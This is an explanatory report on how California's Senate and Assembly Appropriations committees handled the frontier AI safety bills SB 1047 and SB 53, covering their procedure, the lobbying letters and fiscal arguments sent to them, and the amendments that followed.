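# Lobbying at the Appropriations stage of California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

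## How California's fiscal committees decide, and who lobbied them on the two bills

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53, a milder bill, a year later. Before reaching him, each bill had to pass the Appropriations committees of the Senate and the Assembly. Their formal job is to review what a bill would cost the state, but in practice they have broader power because they can stop a bill without debate or explanation. Trade associations, venture investors, AI companies and AI safety groups all tried to influence the outcome, though the committees' procedure limited how they could do so.

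### The route of a Senate bill

A bill that starts in the Senate goes first to one or more policy committees, which examine its merits. For SB 1047, these were Judiciary and Governmental Organization. If the bill would cost the state money, it then goes to Senate Appropriations, and from there to a vote of the whole Senate. The Assembly repeats the sequence with its own policy committees, Assembly Appropriations and a floor vote. If the Assembly has changed the text, as it did with both bills, the Senate votes on whether to accept the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill.

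A costly Senate bill therefore goes through a fiscal stage twice, a few months apart and before different members. Its text can change at nearly every step. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten rounds of amendment, only three of which (30 April, 16 May and 19 August 2024) came while the bill was in an Appropriations committee or on its way out of one.

### The suspense file

Each committee sends bills above a cost threshold to its suspense file, a list of bills it decides together at a later hearing. The two committees' thresholds differ, though press accounts often merge them. Under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025–26, a bill goes on the file if in any one year it would cost the General Fund, the state's main account, $50,000 or more, or a special fund $150,000 or more. The committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2021–22 set the same amounts,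 so they very probably applied in 2024 too. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules* set the threshold at $150,000 from any fund, and also send to the file any bill whose main purpose is to create a commission, a task force or a study.

These thresholds are low for a state whose governor proposed a $322 billion budget in 2025. The Senate committee also counts "cost pressures" as costs, and it ignores any revenue that would offset them. Early versions of SB 1047 would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, and let it charge fees to cover its expenses. Under this rule, the fees could not have kept the bill off the suspense file.

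The committee takes testimony on a bill only at its first hearing. The bill's author can present it or waive presentation by a letter to the chair. Waiving is routine. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025) shows the hearing of 18 August 2025 opening with 285 measures on the agenda and presentation already waived for every bill bound for the suspense file. Supporters, opponents and the state's Department of Finance may still speak, but the rules limit witnesses to the bill's fiscal impact unless a committee member asks about policy. Without such a question, the rules don't allow a company to argue that a bill would drive AI research out of California, or a safety group to argue that it would prevent a catastrophe.

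The members then vote to place the bill on the file. SB 1047 stayed there for ten days in the Senate (6 to 16 May 2024) and eight in the Assembly (7 to 15 August).

At the suspense hearing, the committee's chair announces the results. On 29 August 2025 the chair of Assembly Appropriations, Buffy Wicks, went through a list of 261 bills in alphabetical order by author. The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), shows one motion and one second at the start, which the committee then applied to every bill that passed. Wicks gave each bill's number, a few words of its title and the result. She summarized large amendments in a clause. For a bill on automated decisions in the workplace, she said the committee was striking an appeals process and narrowing employers' obligations, then went on to the next item.

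Bills that the committee holds, which usually ends them for the year, leave even less of a record. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024), from 15 August of that year, gives vote counts for the bills that passed but marks held bills only as "Held in Committee and under submission", so no member had to go on record against them. The list that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) issued after its hearing of 13 August 2026 gives just as little detail.

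CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit newsroom that covers the state capitol, reported that lawmakers decide each bill's fate in secret before the hearing. It called it an open secret that they also use the process to kill controversial bills quietly and to "appease powerful special interests".

### What this leaves a lobbyist to work with

Letters are the part of this lobbying that the public can see. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, published a coalition letter against SB 1047 addressed to the members of Senate Appropriations (SIIA 2024). The letter is dated 8 May, two days after the committee put the bill on the suspense file. The hearing with testimony was over by then, so groups could lobby members only by letter or in private conversation.

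Few people are worth lobbying. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Agenda* (2024) for 6 May lists seven members, led by the chair, Anna Caballero, along with a staff director and six consultants. Wiener was one of the seven. Staff matter because they prepare the committee's amendments, and the Assembly committee urges bill authors in its rules to show staff their drafts before the deadline. Someone who wants different wording can press the author, who may accept it to save the bill, or the chair and staff, since the committee can impose its own changes. RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 1,200 Bills* (2025), a notice from a lobby group for rural counties, lists both kinds of amendment among the possible outcomes and calls the hearings "notably opaque". Lobbyists can also approach house leaders, who control who chairs the committees.

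As a check on rewriting a bill at this stage, the chair of Assembly Appropriations may send it back towards a policy committee if the author's amendments make major policy changes.

Even legislators can't count on the committee discussing their bills with them, and outsiders trying to reconstruct a decision have less to go on. In May 2025 Assembly Appropriations postponed a ticket-resale bill by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, which the ticket platform StubHub and local chambers of commerce had fought. Wicks told reporters that her staff had been in touch with Bryan's office. Bryan said that nobody had ever tried to discuss the bill with him, and that he had taken the silence to mean her concerns were gone.

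Pressure through the press and constituents is directed at the same few people. Several bills on reparations for Black Californians passed in August 2024 despite their high costs, and Wicks told CapRadio, Sacramento's public radio station, that the committee had made them a priority. When asked about AI, she spoke of guardrails that would not stifle innovation. Neither answer was about cost, which suggests that policy arguments reach the committee regardless of the rules on testimony.

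### How many bills survive

On 15 August 2024, Senate Appropriations held 180 of 515 bills (35 per cent) and Assembly Appropriations held 95 of 315 (30 per cent), according to *Belt-Tightening California Lawmakers Kill Hundreds of Bills in Fiscal Committees* (Gillmore, 2024). Together they held 275 of 830, or 33 per cent. CalMatters counted slightly fewer, 173 in the Senate committee and 94 in the Assembly committee, and quoted a lobbyist who put the average over the previous decade at 25 per cent.

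SB 1047 was one of the 315 bills before the Assembly committee, which passed 70 per cent of them. At the bill's first fiscal stage, in May 2024, Senate Appropriations held 87 of 341 bills, so 74 per cent passed (Gillmore, 2024, *California Lawmakers Hold Hundreds of Bills in Suspense Amid Budget Deficit*). Multiplying the two rates (0.745 × 0.698) gives 0.52, so a Senate bill that landed on both suspense files that year had about an even chance of getting off both.

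SB 53 faced similar odds. Senate Appropriations held 29 per cent of 432 bills in May 2025, according to CalMatters. In a tally by party in the California Globe, the committee held 47 per cent of Republican bills and 23 per cent of Democratic ones, with a few postponed bills counted separately. Wiener is a Democrat, so the lower figure is the better comparison for his bill.

Survival is therefore weak evidence that anyone lobbied well. Even if a bill's supporters were so effective that passage through Assembly Appropriations was certain, their bill would be only 1.4 times as likely to survive as the average bill (1 ÷ 0.70), and any realistic effect would be smaller.

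The average may make a bill with organised opponents look safer than it is, and there seems to be no published rate for contested bills alone. Wiener's seat on the Senate committee did not guarantee that it would pass his bills. On the day it passed SB 1047, the committee held his SB 1012, on psychedelic drugs, which some law enforcement groups had opposed.

A held bill does not prove that its opponents won. LAist's *Legislative Survivor* (2023) describes two climate bills that died in Senate Appropriations. The oil industry disliked both bills, but the state also had a $31.5 billion deficit that year, and either fact could explain the result. Amendments are better evidence because one can compare their wording with what each side asked for.

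### The two bills

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, applied to "covered models", which by June 2024 meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The bill required a developer to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down before training it. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure doing $500 million of damage. Other provisions covered outside audits, enforcement by the Attorney General, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. Amendments in August 2024 removed the Frontier Model Division. In his veto message, Newsom accepted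 the need for safety protocols but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading.

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, and Wiener expanded SB 53 in the summer of 2025 to carry out the recommendations in its report. In the September version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed, the heaviest duties fall on developers that pass the same 10²⁶ computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. All developers above the computing threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The bill protects whistleblowers and keeps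 CalCompute, but it does not require audits or a shutdown capability. It became law on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

The dates for SB 53 below come from LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53* and LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The earlier Senate votes come from the California Legislature's floor analysis (2025).

| Step | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 7 February | 7 January |
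| Sent to Senate Appropriations | 23 April | 9 April |
| Senate Appropriations decides | 16 May: do pass as amended, 5–0 | 23 May: passes, 6–0 |
| Senate floor | 21 May: 32–1 | 28 May: 37–0 |
| Sent to Assembly Appropriations | 3 July | 17 July |
| Assembly Appropriations decides | 15 August: do pass as amended, 11–3 | 29 August: passes |
| Assembly floor | 28 August: 48–16 | 12 September: passes |
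| Senate accepts Assembly changes | 29 August: 30–9 | 13 September: 29–8 |
| Governor | 29 September: veto | 29 September: becomes law |

### The organisations

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes or formally backs it, while the legislator who carries it is the author. Each bill had three sponsors, two of which sponsored both. The third was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund for SB 1047 and the Secure AI Project for SB 53. The table gives positions from the Assembly privacy committee's analyses of June 2024 and September 2025. The 2025 analysis came after both of SB 53's fiscal stages, and the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after late amendments.

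| Organisation | What it is | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Advocacy arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that studies catastrophic AI risk | Sponsor | Not listed |
| Encode (earlier Encode Justice) | AI policy group that students founded | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Economic Security California Action | State advocacy group on incomes and corporate power | Sponsor | Sponsor |
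| Secure AI Project | Nonprofit that promotes legislation on severe AI risks | Not listed | Sponsor |
| SEIU California | Labour union federation | Support | Support |
| Anthropic | AI developer, maker of the Claude models | Not listed | Support |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Digital rights group | Support if amended | Not listed |
| California Chamber of Commerce | The state's main general business lobby | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
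| TechNet | Association of technology companies | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Technology trade association | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Technology industry policy group | Oppose | Oppose |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Regional employers' association | Oppose | Oppose |
| Software and Information Industry Association | Software and data trade association | Oppose | Not listed |

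The June 2024 register listed 39 supporters of SB 1047, including AI safety research groups such as Redwood Research, small start-ups and two venture funds. The 19 outright opponents included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply roadwork barriers. Neither list included any of the largest AI developers or Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned publicly against the bill.

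The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, argued that SB 1047 regulated the technology instead of its risky uses and made developers liable for unforeseeable misuse by others. The Chamber of Progress thought the bill would entrench the largest developers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claimed nearly the opposite, that it would help academics and start-ups compete on more equal terms while placing safeguards on the most powerful systems. None of these arguments concerned the bill's cost to the state.

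## SB 1047 in Senate Appropriations, May 2024

### The hearing of 6 May

SB 1047 reached Senate Appropriations with no votes against it. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) lists nine ayes in Senate Judiciary on 2 April and eleven in Governmental Organization on 23 April. Two members did not vote in Judiciary and five did not vote in Governmental Organization, and abstaining can be a mild way of objecting. CalMatters' transcript of the second hearing, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), records Scott Wilk, a Republican on both committees, saying that he had abstained in Judiciary because much of the subject was over lawmakers' heads. He said he had since been reading about AI and would now vote yes, because he would rather err on the side of safety than innovation.

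The Appropriations hearing on 6 May covered 99 measures. Three could go straight to the Senate floor. The rest were candidates for the suspense file, and their authors had all waived their presentations. The chair, Anna Caballero, announced that the Department of Finance had no file on any of the 99 and would send nobody to testify, so the members did not hear the administration's view of what SB 1047 would cost. She asked witnesses to keep to fiscal matters.

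Wiener was on the committee that morning only as a substitute for Senator Angelique Ashby. When Caballero called SB 1047 and asked for supporters, the only person to come forward was Chris Micheli, a lobbyist, who gave his name, said that the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce supported the bill, and thanked the chair. Caballero asked for opponents, saw none, and moved the bill to the suspense file, according to the CalMatters transcript.

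Micheli, a business lobbyist, was the only witness on SB 1047 at the one Senate fiscal hearing that took testimony on it, and he supported the bill. That is surprising, because the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an April staff analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes the supporters in its opening summary as tech companies and labour organisations. Micheli may have misspoken, since he appeared on several bills that morning. But when he later backed SB 970, Ashby's bill on AI technology, he said that the chamber was "also in support of this AI Bill", which makes a slip less likely.

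The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had both spoken against SB 1047 in Governmental Organization two weeks earlier, but neither did so in Appropriations. Opponents could have used the hearing to argue against the bill. Two air quality officials used it to speak against SB 1298, a bill on power plants for data centres, because an existing exemption favoured diesel engines, and one of them proposed an amendment to exclude diesel. Caballero let both finish, although neither mentioned the state's costs. Ten days later the committee passed SB 1298 with an amendment requiring the lowest technologically feasible emissions. The testimony may not have caused the change, but it came early enough to influence it.

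### The coalition's letter of 8 May

Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce signed the coalition letter published by SIIA (2024) on behalf of ten organisations, including TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the state's manufacturers and a national association of advertisers. Daylami copied the letter to the governor's office, Wiener's office and the committee's consultant. The letter's heading gives the hearing date as 16 May, although the committee did not formally set the bill for that day until 10 May.

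Most of the letter repeats a policy argument the chamber had already made. On 23 April its witness, Ben Golombek, had complained of requirements that were "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible", and the letter's second paragraph uses the same phrase. In one passage Daylami still used the term "positive safety determination", although she had explained earlier in the letter that it was out of date.

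The "limited duty exemption", as the bill now called it, was central to the coalition's case. A developer qualified if it could reasonably rule out that its model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. Without the exemption, a developer had heavier duties, including the shutdown and safety protocol requirements. Wiener had made it optional for developers to determine whether they qualified, but the coalition called this "a distinction without a difference" because the criteria had not changed, nor had the duties of a developer that could not meet them.

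The coalition also thought the required certainty was nearly impossible to reach. A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to bring it out. Developers also had to allow a "reasonable margin for safety", and nobody had defined what was reasonable.

Developers might not know whether the bill applied to them, because it also covered models below the computing threshold that could be expected to perform as well as those above it. The coalition argued that size was a poor guide to danger, since a small malicious model could do more harm than a large responsible one.

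The coalition argued in its letter that liability should fall on the user who intended harm. It saw a particular problem for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers cannot monitor every later use, yet the bill would have required them to report safety incidents and build in a way to shut the model down. Penalties could reach 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million on that measure.

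Cloud companies objected to the bill's requirements that they collect identifying information from customers, assess whether a customer meant to deploy a covered model, and be able to cut off a customer's computing in an emergency.

The coalition's remaining objection was that the federal government was already acting. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the riskiest models to notify it and share their safety test results, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was working on testing guidelines. The coalition wanted California to wait for NIST. It feared that the Frontier Model Division would write conflicting standards and store companies' secrets without enough security, and that developers would move their training out of the state.

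Wiener addressed some of these criticisms after the bill had left the committee. His amendments of 5 June, in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), removed the test of similar performance and added the $100 million cost threshold. The amended text required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which it distinguished from full certainty. A model fine-tuned with more than 25 per cent of the computing power used to train the original no longer counted as a derivative of it. The amendments kept the clause on capabilities that outside experts bring out by fine-tuning.

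These changes match the letter closely enough that the coalition's arguments may well have contributed to them. It is harder to say that the letter itself prompted them, because the chamber had made several of the same points in April, and TechNet's lobbyist had said then that he looked forward to working on amendments with Wiener. Talks about the wording were probably under way before the bill reached Appropriations.

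### What the bill would have cost

The coalition made its fiscal case in three sentences of the letter's closing paragraph. It put the cost to the state "in the realm of tens of millions of dollars" in a very difficult budget year, and named the Frontier Model Division and CalCompute as expenses. It also warned that the bill would drive investment away and reduce future tax revenue, both from AI companies and from businesses that use AI. The letter gives no source or breakdown for the tens of millions, doesn't specify whether the cost is one-time or annual, and doesn't estimate the lost revenue.

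Committee staff wrote two analyses of the bill, dated 3 May and 16 May on BillSponsor. The coalition could have taken its figure from the 3 May analysis.

A later estimate for a similar regulator makes the figure plausible. The *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026), sent to Attorney General Rob Bonta that January, concerns a different measure, which would create a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. It estimates that setting up and running the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, but expects fees, assessments and penalties from companies to cover most of that. It says companies might change their research or investment in California in response, but calls the effect on tax revenue uncertain, whereas the coalition had treated it as a near certainty.

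The coalition left out the fees in SB 1047. These would go into a fund that the Frontier Model Division could spend only after the Legislature appropriated the money. The fees could not keep the bill off the suspense file, but the difference between a gross cost of tens of millions of dollars and a much smaller net cost would matter to a member deciding whether the state could afford the bill.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who also opposed the bill, wrote in *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that developers would pay for the division because the state had a $60 billion deficit. He guessed that the division would start with dozens of staff and that filing the paperwork for an exemption would cost a developer tens of thousands of dollars. If he was right, most of the cost that the coalition presented as a burden on the state would have fallen on AI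 companies.

Ball's post also quoted the committee's analysis as listing "increased incarceration costs," which he called one of the bill's leading costs. The bill required developers to certify some of their safety claims under penalty of perjury, which is a felony. Wiener had said prosecutors would use the charge only in extreme cases, against people who lied to the government. Ball took the analysis's mention of incarceration as a sign that the committee disagreed.

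Ball read too much into this. The bill widened the crime of perjury, so it could send more people to prison, and an analyst listing possible costs would have reason to include that even if convictions were likely to be rare. Ball's other evidence was a list of factors that the Frontier Model Division had to consider when drafting model jury instructions. He took the instructions to be for perjury trials, but according to the Senate Judiciary analysis of the March version, they were for "actions brought by individuals injured by a hazardous capability", meaning civil suits.

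The cost of CalCompute is harder to estimate. The bill required the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create it and allowed the department to accept donations and grants, but did not itself appropriate any money. Some opponents liked this part of the bill. Chamber of Progress (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Senate Judiciary on 11 March. Under the heading "CalCompute is commendable", it praised the cluster as a way to speed up the development of AI applications, but it thought the bill's other provisions outweighed this benefit.

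Like Daylami's coalition, Todd O'Boyle, who signed the March letter, objected to regulating developers instead of users and to holding developers responsible for what others did with their models. He quoted the same clause on fine-tuning by outside experts and also thought that no developer could certify a model as safe before training it. But his main economic argument was about competition and rested on the bill's more lenient treatment of models built on existing ones. He did not mention the state's costs. The coalition did not make the competition argument and mentioned CalCompute only as an expense. Chamber of Progress was not among the coalition's ten signatories.

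CalCompute was one of the bill's main attractions for its sponsors. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spent most of her 23 April testimony on it. She compared Meta's plan to buy 350,000 specialised chips with the 68 that Stanford's main AI laboratory had, and presented the cluster as a public investment like the state's funding of stem cell research. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice spoke about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Neither witness estimated what the bill would cost. The sponsors' case for CalCompute responded to critics who thought the bill would hold back innovation, but it did little to reassure a committee looking for savings, because providing more computing would require more state spending.

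### The vote of 16 May

Caballero opened the suspense hearing by warning that the next couple of years would be hard for the budget, and thanked colleagues who had worked to reduce the cost of their bills. Ashby was back in her seat, so Wiener had no vote on SB 1047.

Wiener's bills came up near the end of the hearing. Caballero announced a do pass as amended motion on SB 1047, with amendments to delete "specified provisions" relating to the Frontier Model Division. The motion passed 5–0. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) shows two members not voting. They were probably the committee's two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, who voted no together on many other bills that morning.

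The CalMatters transcript suggests that Wiener proposed the SB 1047 amendment or at least agreed to it. Caballero described the changes to some bills, but not others, as "per the author". For SB 960, another of Wiener's bills, she announced the author's changes and then a further one. For SB 1047 the transcript reads "for the author", which is almost certainly a mishearing of "per the author".

The amendment was modest. The June text kept CalCompute and the Frontier Model Division, which could review developers' certifications, issue guidance and charge fees. Later in June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed restructuring the division and placing it under a new board.

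Ordinary cost-cutting explains the amendment at least as well as the coalition's lobbying does. The coalition had objected to the Frontier Model Division and named it as a cost, so it could claim the amendment as a small success, but its letter asked members to oppose the bill and proposed no change to the division's powers. On the same morning, the committee removed a registry from SB 942, an AI transparency bill. The Department of Technology, which was to house the division, would have been responsible for the registry. The committee also cut the number of meetings for a proposed working group on AI in schools.

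According to the Senate Appropriations Committee results, the committee passed bills on AI in public contracts, a state AI research hub and the government's own use of AI, all by 7–0, so it was not hostile to AI bills in general. It held SB 970, the other AI bill that Micheli had supported, and nobody had testified against that bill either.

The full Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting. The one no vote was the only vote against the bill in five Senate roll calls.

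## SB 1047 in Assembly Appropriations, July and August 2024

Assembly Appropriations was the last committee that could hold SB 1047. The bill reached it on 3 July with hardly any resistance from legislators, having passed the two Assembly policy committees 8–0 and 9–1, according to LegiScan. Opponents had six weeks to stop it there, and the person they mainly had to persuade was the chair, Buffy Wicks. If the bill got through, they would have about two weeks to deny it a majority in the 80-member Assembly. Wicks was also the main person to persuade for anyone who wanted the bill changed rather than stopped. Most of the important letters of that summer date from between 23 July and 15 August.

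### The hearing of 7 August

None of this lobbying took place in the hearing room. On 7 August, Wiener presented two other bills to the committee, one on fees for housing developments and one on speed warnings in new cars. He did not present SB 1047, which went onto the suspense file in a list that the secretary read out.

Members of the public could then comment on suspense bills, but only by giving their name, organisation and position. Wicks had encouraged people to send written testimony through the committee's website. More than a dozen lobbyists for tribes and card rooms commented on a gambling bill, according to the CalMatters transcript. Nobody mentioned SB 1047. Chris Micheli, the bill's only witness in Senate Appropriations, spoke for the same chamber of commerce on two other bills.

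### The investors and the tax argument

The National Venture Capital Association wrote to Wicks the day before the hearing. Its president, Bobby Franklin, made a case better suited to a fiscal committee than most of what opponents had sent the Senate. NVCA (2024) said that more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020. Their employees pay income tax, and their stock market listings bring in capital gains tax, on which the state budget depends heavily, so even a slight migration of start-ups could hurt revenue. Franklin did not estimate how many would leave or what that would cost the state.

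Franklin also seems to have been working from an old version of the bill. He quoted the requirement to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, which was from the spring version. Anthropic had described the newer standard of "reasonable assurance" in writing to the same chair two weeks earlier. Franklin also warned about the burden on small teams without mentioning that the bill now covered only models costing over $100 million to train. In an article after the hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce told its readers that developers must make a "positive safety determination", the term its own coalition had called out of date in May.

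Andreessen Horowitz questioned the $100 million threshold in a question-and-answer piece of 19 June, part of the venture firm's public campaign. In it, Anjney Midha asked whether the sum included researchers' salaries, data and earlier training runs. He also called the computing threshold arbitrary, because growing computing power would make it apply to more start-ups. The August text partly addresses these objections, because it counts only the cost of computing, at average cloud prices, and a model has to pass both thresholds. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new start-ups, and a number of Californian AI companies had also attacked the bill, saying it would stifle innovation, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024).

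### How wages became $1.86 billion

The most specific fiscal argument came three days before the suspense hearing, in *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors that appeared on the Chamber's website. Encina concluded that SB 1047 would cause "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries to close or leave the state. It reported that workers in one "AI-related industry" paid $1.86 billion in state income tax in 2023.

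Encina started with federal industry code 541715 because it covers companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. California had 111,259 workers under that code, who earned $24.0 billion, or an average of $215,968 each. Encina then used the state's tax calculator and assumed that everyone filed as a single person. The result works out to about $16,700 in state tax per worker.

The code covers research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology. It can therefore include laboratories that have never trained an AI model, and it excludes AI teams at companies classified under other codes. The single-filer assumption also raises the figure, because married couples often pay less tax on the same income. So $1.86 billion is a rough estimate of the income tax from a large research sector that includes some AI companies.

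This figure does not measure the bill's effect. The loss would be the figure multiplied by the share of the tax that would disappear because of SB 1047. At 1 per cent, the state would lose about $19 million a year; at 10 per cent, $186 million. Encina gave no share, and said that the potential loss was difficult to quantify because the industry was so young. That is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the confident prediction that companies will leave.

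Encina cited Midha's interview to support its claim that start-ups could not be sure of escaping the bill, so on this point its seemingly independent analysis relied on an investor who was campaigning against the bill. Its argument about established companies was better. Researchers had found ways to bypass the safeguards on several leading models, so a developer might be unable to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk.

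Encina also cited capital gains tax revenue, which it said had risen from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years. It called this a 32 per cent increase, though the correct figure is 132 per cent, and acknowledged that AI companies accounted for only part of the revenue.

### Academics and members of Congress

The academic opponents worried mostly about open-source models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune on 6 August that developers would hesitate to build on a program that someone might later shut down, and that students would lose access to the models they learn from. Researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement that also called AI risk forecasting unscientific.

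The shutdown fear is hard to reconcile with the text as amended that month. As the commentator thezvi pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047*, the bill's definition of a full shutdown covers only models that the developer controls. Copies that other people had downloaded could keep running.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. She objected that the bill relied on federal guidance that did not exist yet and concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes while largely ignoring harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. On 15 August, she and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its current form.

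### The supporters' reassurances

The sponsors spent much of their effort that month presenting the bill as modest. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund called it "light-touch, common-sense legislation", and its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the August amendments reflected months of talks with industry, start-ups and academics. Wiener answered critics with his own letters, accusing them of making false claims. The bill also had the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, which made it harder to present the dispute as one between scientists and politicians.

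Some advocates of regulation were also unconvinced by the bill, but for reasons opposite to the investors'. Casey Mock of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, told Pluribus News (*AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*) that the bill's scope was too narrow and its accountability measures "too performative" for the burden they imposed.

### Anthropic's third position

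In a letter to Wicks dated 23 July, signed by its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, Anthropic took a formal position of "support if amended" and listed the changes it wanted. Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if the Legislature made all the changes, but said that it might or might not do so if the Legislature made only some.

Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", which would require developers of very expensive models to write and publish a safety plan and be honest about following it. The state would not dictate the plan's contents. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. It said its own plan had taken months to draft, and the first attempt to apply it to a product had exposed many ambiguities. It also argued that regulators with no experience building such models might enforce the wrong measures.

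Liability would give developers a reason to write a good plan. If a defect in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share responsibility even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic disagreed on this point with the trade associations, which wanted liability to rest with the user. It reasoned that a developer can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist, whereas a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop.

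The proposal suited Anthropic, which had already published a plan and considered it a reasonable burden. It also required a major concession from Wiener, since the existing text allowed the state to sue a developer for large penalties before any harm had occurred.

### The amendments of 15 August

At the suspense hearing, Wicks announced in one sentence that SB 1047 had passed with "author's amendments" that changed reporting and auditing requirements and narrowed the CalCompute provisions, according to CalMatters. She did not mention that the amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, and the official results from the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2024) do not describe the amendments.

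Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, gave the fullest account of the changes, going through them point by point in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amended text followed on 19 August. The table compares Anthropic's requests with Calvin's list and with the provisions of the amended text that thezvi set out.

| Anthropic's request | The bill after the amendments | Result |
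|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division; let the Government Operations Agency only raise the computing threshold | Division abolished, but the agency also issues safety guidance and rules for auditors | Partly adopted |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Removed | Adopted |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Civil penalties require harm or imminent risk, but the Attorney General can still seek court orders more widely | Partly adopted |
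| Treat the quality of the safety plan as a factor in judging "reasonable care" | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance", and the plan's quality counts | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the state | Developers publish it and also send it to the Attorney General | Partly adopted |
| Drop uniform pricing rules for computing and models | Dropped | Adopted |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Kept | Refused |
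| Make a fine-tuned model a new model only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus a computing threshold | Partly adopted |
| Extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days | 72 hours | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower rules to safety plans and direct employees | Lighter duties for contractors, but they remain covered | Partly adopted |
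| Ask for less exact detail about tests before training | Developers record specific tests before release instead | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage as a remedy | The bill no longer names deletion as a remedy | Partly adopted |
| Exclude military operations from "critical harm" and remove its catch-all clause | Catch-all kept, with no military exclusion in the definition | Refused |

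Three requests succeeded in full, seven succeeded in part and three failed. The change to enforcement before harm matters far more than the pricing rules, so the count is a poor measure of how well either side did.

Some of the partial successes also left a large gap between Anthropic's request and the bill. The two fine-tuning thresholds would have been the same for a $100 million model, but for a $1 billion model Anthropic's would have been $100 million, ten times the bill's. Whether the whistleblowing changes met Anthropic's request is a matter of judgement. Calvin listed the lighter duties for contractors as a concession, but Anthropic later said the bill had not addressed its concern about overly broad protections.

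### Why the bill changed

Cost explains some of the amendments. Wicks opened the hearing by saying that the constrained budget weighed on the committee's decisions, and Pluribus News reported that dropping the Frontier Model Division would probably make the bill cheaper. Removing the perjury penalty also eliminated the possible prison costs listed in the Senate committee's analysis. Other AI bills faced the same pressure. The Assembly committee held a bill for a state AI research hub, which its Senate counterpart had passed unanimously. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Pared to Employment Acts* (2024) reports that lawmakers narrowed a bill on algorithmic discrimination that day to reduce costs.

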